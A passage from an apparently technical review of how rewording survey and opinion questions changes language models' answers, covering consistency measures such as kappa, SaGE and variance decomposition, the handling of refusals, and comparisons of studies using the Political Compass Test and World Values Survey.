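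Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of wordings, without treating one as the original. The observed share, p_o, is the share of pairs of wordings that received the same answer, calculated for each item and averaged over items. The expected share, p_e, is the sum of the squared overall shares of each answer. Suppose a model answers four wordings of each of four items and says "Yes" every time except once. The consistency ratio averages 94%. All pairs match for three items and three of six match for the fourth, so p_o is 0.875. But "Yes" makes up 15 of the 16 answers, so p_e is 0.883 and kappa is −0.07.

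### Open answers

When a model writes a paragraph instead of choosing an option, researchers need a measure of agreement between texts. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) developed one for moral questions. They took 10,000 questions from an existing collection, used a language model to generate five paraphrases of each, and kept the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of quality. After eleven models had answered, a language model turned each question and its answer into a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer seems to follow.

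SaGE, short for Semantic Graph Entropy, treats the rules for one question as points in a graph. The line between rules i and j has a length d_ij, the cosine distance between their embeddings, which is 0 when the two are identical. With n rules, the calculation is:

D_i = Σ_j d_ij (the total distance from rule i to the others)

p_i = D_i / Σ_j D_j

λ = Σ_i D_i / [n(n − 1)] (the average distance between two rules)

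SaGE = 1 − λ × (−Σ_i p_i log p_i) / log n

The equations in the paper use similarity where the equations above use distance, and they omit the minus sign. As written, they would give scores of 1 or more, but the highest published score is 0.68. The version above gives identical rules a score of 1 and is probably what Bonagiri and colleagues computed.

If three of four rules are identical and the fourth is 0.8 away from each of them, the average distance is 0.4 and SaGE is 0.64. If the rules instead form two identical pairs 0.6 apart, the average distance is again 0.4, but SaGE is 0.60. The entropy term lowers the score slightly more for an even split than for a single outlier, though the score depends mostly on the average distance.

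To test the measure, annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same. SaGE correlated with their judgements at 0.56 when computed on the answers and 0.59 when computed on the rules. BERTScore, which measures only how similar two texts are, reached 0.52 and 0.53, so SaGE's advantage is modest. The choice between answers and rules has a larger effect on how the models rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent on answers, at 0.68, but scored 0.48 on rules, where Llama 2 13B led with 0.58. Some of that drop may come from the model that wrote the rules.

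SaGE does not correct for chance, so a model that answers every moral question with "It depends on your values" would score close to 1. Two contradictory rules may also score as consistent, because adding a "not" can leave a sentence's embedding almost unchanged.

In one experiment with SaGE, Bonagiri and colleagues asked the same questions five times at different temperatures, and consistency fell as the temperature rose. When they used five paraphrases instead, temperature made almost no difference. They conclude that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model. A simpler reading is that rewording had already varied the answers so much that extra randomness added little.

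### Splitting the variance

A more direct approach is to measure how much of the variation comes from each source. The law of total variance divides the variance of any set of numbers into the variance of group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Let y be one answer, i the item and p the wording. Grouping the answers by item gives:

Var(y) = Var_i(E[y | i]) + E_i[Var(y | i)]

The last term is the average variance inside an item, and grouping by wording splits it again:

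Var(y | i) = Var_p(E[y | i, p]) + E_p[Var(y | i, p)]

Substituting the second line into the first gives three parts:

Var(y) = Var_i(E[y | i]) + E_i[Var_p(E[y | i, p])] + E_i E_p[Var(y | i, p)]

total variance = item variance + wording variance + sampling variance

Kunievsky and Evans call these intent sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. They divide each by the total, so that the shares sum to one.

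In the tax example, the four means average 4.625 and their variance is 0.683, using a divisor of 3. This slightly overstates the wording variance, because each mean comes from only 30 draws and so includes some chance variation. Subtracting the sampling variance divided by the number of draws (0.12/30 = 0.004) corrects for this and leaves 0.68. If the other items in the questionnaire behaved similarly and the item variance were 1.2, the total variance would be 2.0, with 60% from items, 34% from wording and 6% from sampling.

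The correction is tiny here, but with a sampling variance of 2 and five draws per wording it would be 0.4. Kunievsky and Evans avoid the problem by fitting a mixed-effects model, which estimates all three variances together:

y_ipk = μ + u_i + v_ip + ε_ipk

Here μ is the overall mean, u_i is the item's deviation from it, v_ip is the further deviation of one wording, and ε_ipk is the chance error in draw k. This statistical model gives less weight to averages that rest on few draws. As a rough rule, the uncorrected calculation is considered stable only when most wordings have at least 20 to 30 answers.

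Their experiment used numerical estimates instead of opinions. GPT-4.1 wrote questions such as how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of a given activity. Each question had twelve versions, which in this example named different activities, such as running, reading or gardening. GPT-4.1 also paraphrased each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families each answered ten paraphrases of every version 25 times, for about 1.8 million answers.

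Differences between items explained around 20% of the variance for the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and around 50% for the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The average share of variance explained by wording is uncertain, because the paper reports 0.157 in one check and 0.266 in another, apparently from the same statistical model, without explaining the difference. These figures support only a rough estimate of between a sixth and a quarter.

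The questions differ widely, which the averages don't show. One question asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some paraphrases got answers of around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others often more than 100. Wording accounted for 69% of the variance in one model's answers to this question. On a question about bicycles crossing a bridge, the smallest model gave nearly the same spread of answers for every time of day, and 93% of the variance was sampling variance.

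The bicycle question shows why a low wording share isn't enough. Kunievsky and Evans also compute the meaningful variability share, which is item variance divided by the sum of item and wording variance. The two smallest models score higher on it than the larger ones, mainly because their answers vary so little with anything in the prompt. The larger models score higher on a second index, the harmonic mean of this share and the item share, which is high only if a model's answers also differ between items.

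Each of these shares depends on the sampling temperature and the choice of items as well as on the model. Lowering the temperature reduces the sampling variance, which raises the other two shares even if the wording effect stays the same size. The energy question has a large item variance almost by design, because running and reading use very different amounts of energy. A questionnaire made up entirely of left-wing proposals would give a consistently left-wing model a small item variance, and so an alarmingly large wording share. Studies should therefore report the variances themselves, in scale points, next to the shares.

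When answers have no order, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy and use the same subtraction as in the tax example. In that example, wording accounts for 61% of the entropy within the item but 85% of the variance, because variance depends on the distance between the threes and the fives. They do not apply the correction for chance to entropy, so their estimates probably overstate wording's share somewhat when there are few draws.

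The Wasserstein distance also gives an upper bound on the wording variance. If no two wordings of an item produce answer distributions more than ε apart, the wording variance is at most ε²/2. If ε is half a standard deviation of the answers, wording can account for at most 12.5% of the total variance.

### A margin of error that includes wording

The variances determine how precise a stated value is. A researcher who used a single wording with the average sampling variance of 0.12 would report a standard error of √(0.12/30), or about 0.06. That describes how much the mean would change if the same prompt ran again. It doesn't describe how far the mean is from what the model would say on average over all reasonable wordings. With m wordings and k draws of each, the standard error for that is:

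SE = √(wording variance / m + sampling variance / (m × k))

| Design | Usual standard error | Counting wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 30 draws | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 1 wording, 120 draws | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| 4 wordings, 30 draws each | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 40 wordings, 3 draws each | 0.03 | 0.13 |

More draws of one phrasing don't reduce the wording error, because the wording variance is divided only by the number of wordings. Even a million draws would leave the standard error at 0.82. The last three designs each use 120 draws, and spreading them over 40 wordings makes the estimate six times as precise as using a single wording.

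Four wordings are also too few to measure the wording variance well. If the wording effects are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the mean of 4.6 runs from about 3.3 to 5.9, so the model's stated value on taxing the rich could be anything from mild disagreement to clear agreement.

All of this assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the item's possible wordings. Near-copies make the wording variance look too small, and it misses any slant that all the paraphrases share. Kunievsky and Evans generated 500 paraphrases per question and kept the ten that differed most from each other, so their wording share is probably higher than ordinary rewording would give.

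A single wording can also account for most of the wording variance. In the example, removing the "overtaxed" wording reduces that variance from 0.68 to about 0.02. The researcher should check whether that sentence is a paraphrase of the same question and, if it is, keep it.

### How the reading method changes the result

The same model can look more or less robust depending on how the researcher reads its answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey: reading the probability of the option letter, scoring the whole answer (such as "A. Strongly agree") by its perplexity, and sampling ten written answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens. They varied the prompt style and the order or labels of the options, but not the wording of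 the questions, so the results don't directly measure the effect of paraphrasing.

They measured the mismatch rate, which is how often the top answer changes, and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. Answers read with the perplexity method changed least overall. Written answers were not consistently more stable than letter probabilities when the prompt style changed, which qualifies what Wang and colleagues found in *Look at the Text*. For the Llama and Qwen models, written answers were more stable when the options changed. Larger models were more robust with every method of reading their answers.

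Part of the advantage of perplexity may be an artefact. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and each full answer has four tokens, the last three of which are certain given the letter. Averaging over the four tokens turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.59 and 0.41. Flatter distributions tend to lie closer together, so the distance between prompts shrinks even if the model reacts just as strongly. Flattening can't explain all of the advantage, because for some models the top answer also changed less often, and flattening answers of equal length doesn't change the top answer.

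A model can be more robust than another on one measure and less robust on the other. Most models without instruction training changed their top answer more often than their instruction-trained versions did, even though their answer distributions moved less. The models without instruction training had nearly tied options, so a small shift was enough to change the top answer.

The results also depended on which token the researchers read for each answer. Language models often have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, and for some models, switching between them changed the top answer on more than half the questions. Shen and colleagues therefore counted both.

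They also point out that a method which gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust and meaningless. To test whether the readings carried information, they added a country to the prompt and checked whether the answers moved towards those of that country's population. Letter probabilities usually moved most, and written answers hardly moved for several models. Those models' written answers may therefore be stable partly because they don't respond to the prompt at all.

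### Refusals and invalid answers

Every measure so far assumes that the model gave an answer, but rewording can change whether it does. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models from 2025 on 150 prompts with five rewordings each, at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for only a label or a single choice, about 78% of the replies to its rewordings were not among the allowed answers, often because the model wrote conversational prose. The tasks weren't opinion surveys and some of the rewordings expanded the prompt, so the figure may not apply to surveys. But a program that accepts only an exact "Agree" would record many such replies as changed or missing answers.

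A person or a second model can usually recover the answer from a reply in the wrong format, such as "I'd lean towards agreeing", but a refusal contains no answer. Studies treat replies without a recoverable answer in different ways, which can produce different stated values from the same replies. For example, if a wording gets twenty sixes and ten refusals, the share of sixes is 100% when refusals are excluded and 67% when they are counted.

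| Treatment | Mean |
|---|---|
| Leave the refusals out | 6.0 |
| Spread them equally over the seven options | 5.3 |
| Count each as a neutral 4 | 5.3 |
| Assume the lowest or highest possible answer | 4.3 to 6.3 |

Shen and colleagues spread invalid answers equally over the options, since these answers don't show which one the model prefers. This doesn't change which option is most common, but it moves the mean towards the middle of the scale. If one wording got a mix of sixes and refusals and another got thirty sixes, their means could differ by 0.7 points, even though the only observed difference is how often the model refused.

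Kunievsky and Evans discarded replies without a definite answer and resampled until they had 25 definite answers, stopping after 125 attempts. The average therefore describes the model only when it answers, and a wording that the model refuses to answer four times out of five can produce as full a sample as one it always answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which studies questions with correct answers, counts "Abstain" as a separate label. This works well for the consistency ratio, entropy and kappa, but not for an average rating.

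For stance scores, it's best to treat refusals as missing data. The researcher computes the mean from the valid answers, reports the refusal rate for each wording, and gives the range of means that results from replacing all refusals with the lowest answer or all with the highest. Leaving refusals out is safe only if they are unrelated to the position the model would have taken, and a model trained to avoid controversy may well refuse most often where its answer would have been most extreme. A change from agreement to refusal is an effect of wording, but it should be counted separately from flips.

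## How often the answer to one question changes when it is reworded

Most language models tested so far give different answers to two wordings of the same opinion question roughly 10% to 25% of the time. In one careful test, the best model did so about 5% of the time, the same rate as people. Some studies conclude that models answer consistently when a question is reworded, and others that the answers are too unstable to interpret, but their experimental results differ less than their conclusions.

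### The 2024 experiments

*Yes, no, maybe?* (Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, 2024) tested language models on 500 paraphrases of each of the 62 Political Compass statements, or 31,000 sentences in all. Most studies at the time used fewer than ten paraphrases per statement. The study's data and code, published as ZurichNLP's *llm-response-stability*, include two such sets, one written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models tested range from BERT, which fills in missing words, to the chat model GPT-4o. Each model had to choose between two answers.

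Testing many paraphrases makes it possible to find rare flips. If 1 wording in 100 reverses a model's answer, 5 paraphrases have about a 5% chance of including such a wording, and 500 have about a 99% chance. Haller and colleagues found that even models with high overall stability flipped on particular paraphrases. Each model's stability also varied considerably from statement to statement, so a model that is stable on average can still change its answer constantly on a few statements. Models that generate text, rather than fill in blanks, often gave neither of the two permitted answers.

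Hardly anyone can read 31,000 paraphrases closely, and a rare change in the answer could come from a rare paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. If a model changes its answer on 1 wording in 500, someone has to check that this wording still asks the same question before counting the change as paraphrase sensitivity.

*Beyond prompt brittleness* used only three paraphrases per statement but compared the models with people. Ceron and colleagues had six models choose one of two sides on each of the 239 ProbVAA statements, which come from seven European countries. They drew 30 answers per prompt and accepted a stance only if the 95% interval for its share of the draws excluded both 45% and 55%, which takes about 22 matching answers. When a model falls short, it has no settled answer to that prompt for a paraphrase to change. Llama 2 70B met the standard on more than 80% of the statements,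 while Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XXL did so on only about 40%.

For the human comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements and one paraphrase of each. The first column of figures below shows Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original and to the paraphrase. The other two columns come from rewording the instruction in six ways for all 239 statements. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

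| | Item reworded: kappa | Instruction reworded: alpha | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 74.8% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.66 | 0.58 | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 51.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 35.9% |

With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.90 means that at most about 5% of the answers changed, and 0.52 means at most about 24%. Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students, and every other model was much less consistent. The comparison probably makes the students look a little more consistent than they are, because someone who recognizes a statement can repeat the earlier answer, while the models saw each version in a separate prompt.

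Models also differed in which kind of rewording affected them more. GPT-3.5 was steadier when the instruction changed, and Llama 2 70B when the statement changed. The two columns cover different numbers of statements, so small gaps between them mean little, but a researcher can't test one kind of rewording and assume the same result for the other. Some of the instructions also differed in meaning. One told the model to say whether it agreed with a statement, while another told it to label the statement "favorable" or "detrimental" with long-term effects in mind. A person could think a law beneficial in the long run and still oppose it because it is unfair to people now.

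Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached that year's most favourable conclusion about models' consistency. Their total of 8,005 questions counts every paraphrase and translation, and about 760 of the questions are distinct, covering 180 topics. GPT-4 proposed the topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, wrote the questions and reworded them, giving each question about five wordings. Two of the authors read all the English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. One of the three had changed "Should the government provide a path to citizenship" into a question about whether doing so is the government's responsibility. This standard is stricter than the one in Alhetelah and Ahmad's free-university example, which accepted "would it be fair" as a paraphrase of "do you believe".

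Moore and colleagues measured the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. For each question, they found the distribution closest on average to the distributions for the separate wordings, and defined inconsistency as their average distance from it. Inconsistency is 0 if all wordings give the same probabilities and at most about 0.46 with two options. The published formula averages Jensen-Shannon divergences, but the maximum is about 0.46 only if one uses natural logarithms and takes the square root of each divergence before averaging, so the code probably does that.

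On controversial US topics, models with 34 billion or more parameters were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who took the same test. Memory may have helped the people stay consistent, since each of them answered every paraphrase of a question. The result did not extend to the small models in the study, most of which were influenced by the order of the options.

In the fourth experiment, from *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They tested 19 models in 107 languages, but to limit the cost they ran the paraphrase test only on Llama 3 8B and 70B, in 14 languages. They used five paraphrases of each prompt and set the temperature to zero.

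At least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer in 75.9% of cases. A coin toss would manage 37.5%. Jin and colleagues add that the figure rises when three matching answers are enough, but with two options three out of five always match. Their average pairwise accuracy is more informative: two paraphrases of the same dilemma got the same answer 81% of the time. If every reply picked a side, the two figures together imply this split:

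| Five paraphrases of one dilemma | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| All five get the same answer | about 65% |
| Four against one | about 11% |
| Three against two | about 24% |

In roughly a third of cases, at least one of five wordings changed a model's choice of who the car should save. Jin and colleagues call the outputs "relatively consistent", which is fair for a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, but a study that used only one wording would have recorded many choices that another wording reverses. Some of this variation may be due to translation. Google Translate produced the dataset's non-English versions, and an awkward Khmer or Yoruba sentence could change an answer for reasons unrelated to the rewording. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than the 8B version.

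### World Values Survey items under ten kinds of change

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models 62 items from the World Values Survey. They changed the questions and answer options in ten ways and ran every version 25 times, for more than 167,000 simulated interviews. *QSTN* reports that between 29% and 66% of answers from four of these models stayed the same after a full paraphrase, and these figures appear to come from the same experiment.

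Those percentages look alarming next to the 2024 results partly because the criterion is extremely strict. Rupprecht and colleagues count a response as fully robust only if the distribution of answers is exactly the same before and after the change. Suppose a model answers 5 with a probability of 98% and 4 otherwise. Two batches of 25 answers to the identical prompt would match exactly only about 46% of the time. If the probability of answering 5 is 90%, they would match less than 20% of the time. Without a repeat run of the unchanged prompt as a baseline, we can't tell how much of the instability comes from the wording.

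Comparisons between kinds of change are safer, because chance affects them all in much the same way. In most models, paraphrasing the question reduced robustness more than replacing single words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with reversed answer options gave the lowest robustness in every model except Phi-3.5 mini. Larger models were generally more robust. Most models were less robust on ten-point scales than on four-point ones, partly because two distributions over ten options have more ways to differ.

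The order of the options also had a large effect. All nine models favoured whichever option came last, the opposite of the preference for "A" that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in older models. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first, a far larger change than any paraphrase result in this section.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the paraphrase figures. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning of the questions. Some topics also produced few valid answers to compare. On questions about elections, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no valid answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording.

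### Opinion questions compared with factual ones

If rewording changed answers to factual questions just as often, the instability would be a general property of prompting, not specific to values. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, using three sets of questions with correct answers (school science, academic subjects and cultural knowledge) and three without (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered at temperature zero and had to pick a listed option. The figures are average consistency ratios.

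| Kind of change | Opinion questions | Factual questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that opinion questions are less stable (0.787 on average overall) than factual ones (0.849). Those averages give each row equal weight, so about two thirds of the difference comes from option order and format. About a ninth comes from paraphrases and almost none from synonyms.

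In this study, a paraphrase rewords only the instruction and leaves the item unchanged. The value of 0.888 in the paraphrase row therefore applies to changes such as replacing "Choose the option you agree with" with "Select the answer closest to your view", while "The rich are too highly taxed" stays the same. The synonym row might be closer to item paraphrasing, but it is unclear from the description whether the replaced words are in the item, the instruction or both.

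The rows are also hard to compare because the consistency ratio depends on the number of variants, which Kamal and colleagues don't give for each row. A model that chose between two answers with equal probability would average 0.75 with two variants, 0.69 with five and 0.62 with ten. The number matters much less for stable models. One that gives its usual answer 90% of the time scores about 0.91 with two variants and 0.90 with ten. The missing numbers are therefore mainly a problem for comparing the low values in the table. The ratio also can't fall below one divided by the number of variants, so an average of 0.328 requires at least four different orders for some of the items.

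The option-order row has a bigger problem, because when the options move, the researcher can compare answers either by their content ("strongly agree" both times) or by their letter ("A" both times). For example, a question with four options might be shown in four orders, with a different option first each time.

| Model | Ratio by content | Ratio by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0.25 | 1.00 |
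| Always picks the same content | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Comparing answers by letter after shuffling the options reverses the meaning of the score, because a model that keeps its view will often change letters. Kamal and colleagues explain that they mapped substituted labels, such as numerals, back to the original options. For shuffled options, they write only that they tracked the correct answer "when one exists", and opinion items have no correct answer. If they compared the opinion answers by letter, a model that chose the same option wherever it appeared would score close to 0.328.

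If Kamal and colleagues did compare content, the four orders above would produce a score of 0.328 if the models followed position on about 90% of the opinion items and content on the rest. For the factual questions, the share following position would be about 69%. The factual score gives a way to check this very strong position effect. A model's most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the correct one, so average accuracy can't exceed average consistency. A ratio of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got at most 48.5% of the shuffled factual questions right. Some small models may be that weak, but plenty of models in these four families do better on school science. Kamal and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy, versions or sizes, so it's unclear whether the models were poor or the scoring mixed letters with content. Until they publish the mapping, the option-order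 row is best left out of any argument about opinions.

The paraphrase gap of 0.050 doesn't have this problem, since the options stay in place. But it may not show that opinions are less stable in the sense that matters, because the ratio ignores how far an answer moves. A shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a shift from "agree" to "disagree", and factual questions rarely have neighbouring options that mean nearly the same thing. Counting only flips on the opinion items, such as from "agree" to "disagree", would show whether the gap remains.

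In the statistical tables, the test values for each dataset across all models are identical to those for Gemma alone, so at least one set is mislabeled. The study is safest to use as evidence that these models usually keep their answer when the instruction changes, on opinions as well as facts.

### Why some studies report consistency and others don't

Much of the apparent conflict between the results disappears when they are converted to the same unit, the share of pairs of wordings that get different answers. The kappas give an upper limit on this share. The consistency ratio gives a range, because 0.888 could mean that a few items split evenly or that many items have one wording that gets a different answer from the rest.

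| Study | Models | What changed | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond prompt brittleness* | Llama 2 70B | Item | at most about 6% |
| *Beyond prompt brittleness* | The other five | Item | at most 17% to 24% |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Prompt | 19% |
| Kamal and colleagues | Four families, opinion items | Instruction | 11% to 22% |

Alhetelah and Ahmad report a consistency ratio of about 90% for their best models, which means the answer changes between two wordings 13% to 20% of the time. "90% consistent" and "81% pairwise accuracy" therefore describe much the same behaviour.

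Counting every question whose answer changes at least once gives a higher rate than counting individual changed answers, and that rate rises with the number of wordings tested. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of departing from a model's usual answer, about 23% of questions will show a change with five wordings, 34% with eight and 99% with a hundred. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), answers to 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions were inconsistent across eight prompts, but on 68.1% of the questions, at least six of the eight prompts gave the majority answer. The same results could be used to argue either that models have no stable views or that their views are mostly stable.

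Measures that use probabilities can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an item has two possible answers and five wordings, and the second column lists the probabilities of "agree".

| Model | Probability of "agree" | Consistency ratio | Moore and colleagues' distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 | 60% | 0.01 |
| Decided, with one odd wording | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 100% | 0.12 |

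The ratio makes the undecided model look unstable because it uses only each wording's most probable answer. The distance makes the model look almost perfectly consistent, which in a way it is, since it has no preference under any wording. This is a reason to be cautious about Moore and colleagues' finding that, in most pairs, base models are more consistent than the chat models built from them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models' answers were close to uniform once averaged over option orders, and two near-uniform distributions are always close to each other.

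*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026) reports the opposite result. It varied the answer scale on 1,235 OpinionQA questions, using five rewordings and six orders of the options. Base models were unstable, and training to follow instructions roughly halved the variance. Both results can be right, because one study reworded the question and the other varied the scale, and a base model that picks answers by position will change its answers a lot when the scale changes. This is also consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that base models' answer distributions moved less than those of the trained versions, while the base models' top answers changed more often.

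Studies also differ in what they count as rewording. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, vary yes-or-no questions with synonyms, antonyms, and weaker and stronger phrases that seek agreement. A synonym should not change the answer, but an antonym may call for the opposite answer, and a phrase like "don't you think" pushes the respondent to agree. An average over all four would therefore not measure how often paraphrasing changes the answer.

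The choice of models also explains much of the difference between studies. In the four experiments that compare sizes, larger models are generally more consistent, and the studies that find the least consistency rely heavily on small ones. Moore and colleagues make this point about earlier work, and the kappas from *Beyond prompt brittleness* support it, though they cover only six models and GPT-3.5 did no better than Flan-T5.

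The chat models that Moore and colleagues tested were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. The difference is clearest across related questions rather than paraphrases. Llama 3 70B scored about 0.4 out of a possible 0.46 for inconsistency on euthanasia, and zero on women's rights. Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, since someone can object to euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal. But a questionnaire full of divisive statements will probably produce more changes than one that includes uncontroversial topics. The comparison in which large models did as well as people used only controversial topics, so uncontroversial topics can't explain that result.

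How to judge a rate of change depends most on the baseline. A 5% rate seems less like a measurement flaw when students change their answers at the same rate. The human rate is the right standard for judging whether a model resembles a human respondent, but not for judging the model's position on a particular item, because a changed answer makes that position uncertain whether or not people change theirs too. Röttger and colleagues were concerned with models' positions on particular items when they found that small changes to the instruction produced opposite answers. Moore and colleagues were asking something closer to whether models resemble human respondents.

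### Tests on current models

Few studies have tested individual opinion questions on the strongest models of 2026. The experiments above mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, and Kamal and colleagues name only the model families. The newest models Alhetelah and Ahmad tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025. *PoliticsBench* covers models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, but it measures how much the alignment score for a whole role-play varies between paraphrases, not how often the answer to a single question changes. Li and colleagues tested recent models in *ProtectionBench* and found no clear shift, but they used scenes instead of survey items, with only one rewrite per scene. An average shift near zero can also result from many individual changes that cancel out.

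The trend with size suggests that today's largest models would change their answers less often than the ones in these experiments. The rate is unlikely to be zero, since even the steadiest models in *Yes, no, maybe?* changed their answers on some paraphrases. Models that now decline to take sides could also look steadier because they give the same non-answer every time, so a new test would have to report refusals separately. The test needn't be large, since twenty checked wordings of each Political Compass statement, each asked ten times, would produce 12,400 short answers per model.

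## Whether overall scores and model rankings survive rewording

Researchers usually combine models' answers to a questionnaire into a position on a map, a score or a ranking of models. Rewording the questions changes perhaps 10% to 25% of the individual answers. The overall result can stay the same if those changes go in different directions, but it shifts if most of them go in the same direction.

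### From 62 answers to two coordinates

The Political Compass Test gives every possible answer a weight, and the weights add up to the two coordinates. The exact weights are proprietary, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) recovered them almost perfectly by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting a linear formula to the resulting scores. Eighteen statements count only towards the economic axis, 43 only towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, more than twice the 0.47 points that a social statement moves the social coordinate.

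Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took their weights from earlier work and scored the test like this:

economic coordinate = (sum of the economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = (sum of the social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

The constants only convert the sums to the map's scale. Value profiles are often simpler. Each score is the average answer to the items about one value, after reversing the answers to any items that state its opposite.

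### When errors cancel and when they add up

In the earlier example about taxing the rich, the wording variance was 0.68 on a seven-point scale. A researcher who asks that item in one randomly chosen wording will typically be off by √0.68, or 0.82 points. Suppose every item has an error of this size and the score is the average over n items. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two items, the typical error of the score is:

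error = 0.82 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The last column below shows a different case, in which rewording raises every answer by 0.3 points.

| Items | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Errors correlated at 0.1 | Every answer shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 43 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Independent errors almost cancel out in a long questionnaire, but a shift shared across items stays the same size however many items there are. Even when errors are only weakly correlated, adding items beyond the first few dozen barely improves the overall score's accuracy.

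Rewording the instruction is more likely than rewording the items to shift all the answers together, because the same instruction accompanies every item. Each item gets its own paraphrase, so the errors from rewording items should be closer to independent, unless the paraphraser slants them all the same way.

Whether a shared shift changes the total score also depends on how the questionnaire is balanced. If a new instruction makes a model agree more with everything, the effect largely cancels on the economic axis, where agreement counts as left-wing for nine statements and right-wing for the other nine. The social axis splits 12 to 31, which leaves the effect of 19 statements uncancelled. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model giving the same extreme answer to every statement would score 0 on the economic axis but land 4.36 points from the centre on the social one. Adding more statements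 with the same split wouldn't correct this imbalance.

Cancelling can also hide a failure. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, landed close to the centre of the map. It chose a "strongly" option for almost 80% of the statements, but only half its answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, as expected from a model that ignores the content. Its averages are very stable under rewording, but they don't measure its politics. About 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, so its position does reflect the statements, though nearly a third of its answers pointed the other way.

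This stability comes from averaging over 300 combinations of language, instruction and format. If a model answers at random, its score from a single run has a standard deviation of 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A researcher who ran the test once could easily conclude that the model was moderately left-wing.

### Rewording only the instruction

The best-known evidence against political scores comes from Röttger and colleagues, who in 2024 tested two models with ten wordings of the instruction. To get usable answers, they told the models they had to pick an option "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9), with the economic coordinate first, when asked how it "perceives" each statement, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

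They describe this as 117.1% more left-leaning and 126.3% more libertarian. These percentages make the shift sound larger than it is on the map because each is the movement divided by the model's initial distance from zero. GPT-3.5 moved 1.7 points on the economic axis and 2.5 on the other, or 3.0 points in a straight line, on a map 20 points wide. Moving back the same distance on the economic axis would be a fall of only 53%, and a model that started at −0.1 and moved 1.7 points left would be 1,700% more left-leaning.

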